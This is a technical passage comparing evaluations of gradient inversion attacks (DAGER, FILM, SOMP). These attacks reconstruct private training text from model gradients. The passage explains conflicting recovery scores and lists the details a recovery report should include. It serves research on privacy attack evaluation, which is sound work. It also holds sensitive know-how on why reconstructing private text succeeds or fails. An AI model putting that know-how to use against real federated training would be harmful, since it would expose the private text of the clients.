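Exact recovery of long, unusual text hardly needs a baseline. DAGER perfectly recovered 512 tokens of a particular court document, which no language model could have guessed. A baseline matters most for partial scores, short texts and standard phrases.

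### Why DAGER scores near 100 in one paper and zero in another

Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no exact sentences in any of their tests. DAGER's failure is unsurprising in tests with more tokens than the model's hidden dimension. But their smallest test had at most 256 tokens, well below the hidden dimension of every model they used, and from DAGER's original results we would expect almost perfect recovery there.

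Much of the conflict comes from differences in the training task and the score. Most of the results in *DAGER* come from classification, where every token affects the part of the gradient that the attack uses. Shrikanth and colleagues used next-token prediction, where DAGER cannot recover a text's last token, so DAGER's exact sentence rate is zero even if it recovers every other token.

*DAGER* also includes a next-token test, with ROUGE scores above 99. Losing the last word of a 20-word review would lower ROUGE-1 to about 97, so the missing final token was probably a full stop in most cases. Common ROUGE software ignores punctuation, so the same output could score over 99 on ROUGE and zero on exact recovery.

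Partial scores can show whether the missing token is the whole explanation. If DAGER recovered the first seven tokens of every eight-token text, it would score 0.87 on BLEU-2 and 0.92 on ROUGE-2 under Shrikanth and colleagues' formulas. Much lower scores in their smallest test would point to another problem.

The type of model is unlikely to be the cause. *SOMP* reports that its own version of DAGER scored a ROUGE-1 of 98.5 on batches of four short sentences with GPT-J, one of the models that Shrikanth and colleagues used.

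The implementation may have contributed to DAGER's low scores. Shrikanth and colleagues stopped any DAGER search that reached ten million candidates, discarded its unfinished results and recorded the run as zero. In the smallest test, a search that rejected all false beginnings would need at most about 65,000 candidates (32 texts × 8 positions × 256 possible tokens). A run could reach the cap only if many false beginnings passed, which would suggest that DAGER's thresholds did not suit the model.

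They also left out the rank cutoff that lets DAGER recover part of a batch that is slightly too large. When they added the cutoff in some of the failed cases, DAGER still produced no candidates.

The way recovered texts are paired with originals probably isn't responsible. An exact recovery has a ROUGE-L of 1 with its original, so for texts of equal length, no pairing can give a higher total than one that matches the two.

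The results for the other two attacks conflict less with earlier work. The researchers ran FILM on models that had not trained on the private text, which removed its main advantage. They had no code from SOMP's developers, so they wrote their own version from the paper's description. Their explanation of the failures covers DAGER and FILM but not SOMP, so an error in their version of SOMP remains possible.

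The two papers are therefore compatible on most points. A simple test could settle the rest by running DAGER's public code on the smallest configuration and removing the last token from every original before scoring. If the exact sentence rate rose to nearly 100%, the missing token would explain the zero. If it stayed near zero, the thresholds or the implementation would be the likely cause.

### What a report should state

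The table lists the details needed to interpret a recovery score and gives them for one of DAGER's best-known results, the recovery of 32 Rotten Tomatoes reviews from a GPT-2 gradient.

| Detail | What *DAGER* provides |
|---|---|
| Model and training stage | Pre-trained GPT-2 with a hidden dimension of 768 and a new, random classification layer |
| Task | Sorting reviews into two classes |
| Attacker | Honest-but-curious server with one client's gradient, without the labels or text lengths |
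| Amount of text | 32 reviews, typically of 10 to 27 words; no token count for these batches |
| Scores | ROUGE-1 of 98.0 and ROUGE-2 of 97.8, without padding; no name for the scoring library |
| Pairing of recovered texts with originals | Missing |
| Variation | 100 batches, with 95% margins of 1.7 and 1.8 points; no worst batch |
| Exact sentence rate and precision | Missing |
| Score without the gradient | Missing, but unlikely to matter for scores this high |
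| Search limits and failures | At most ten million candidate sentences per text length, and a rank cutoff for batches that are too large |

Readers could fill in most of the missing details by running the public code. The most useful addition would be the share of sentences recovered exactly, because readers could compare it directly with the results of Shrikanth and colleagues.
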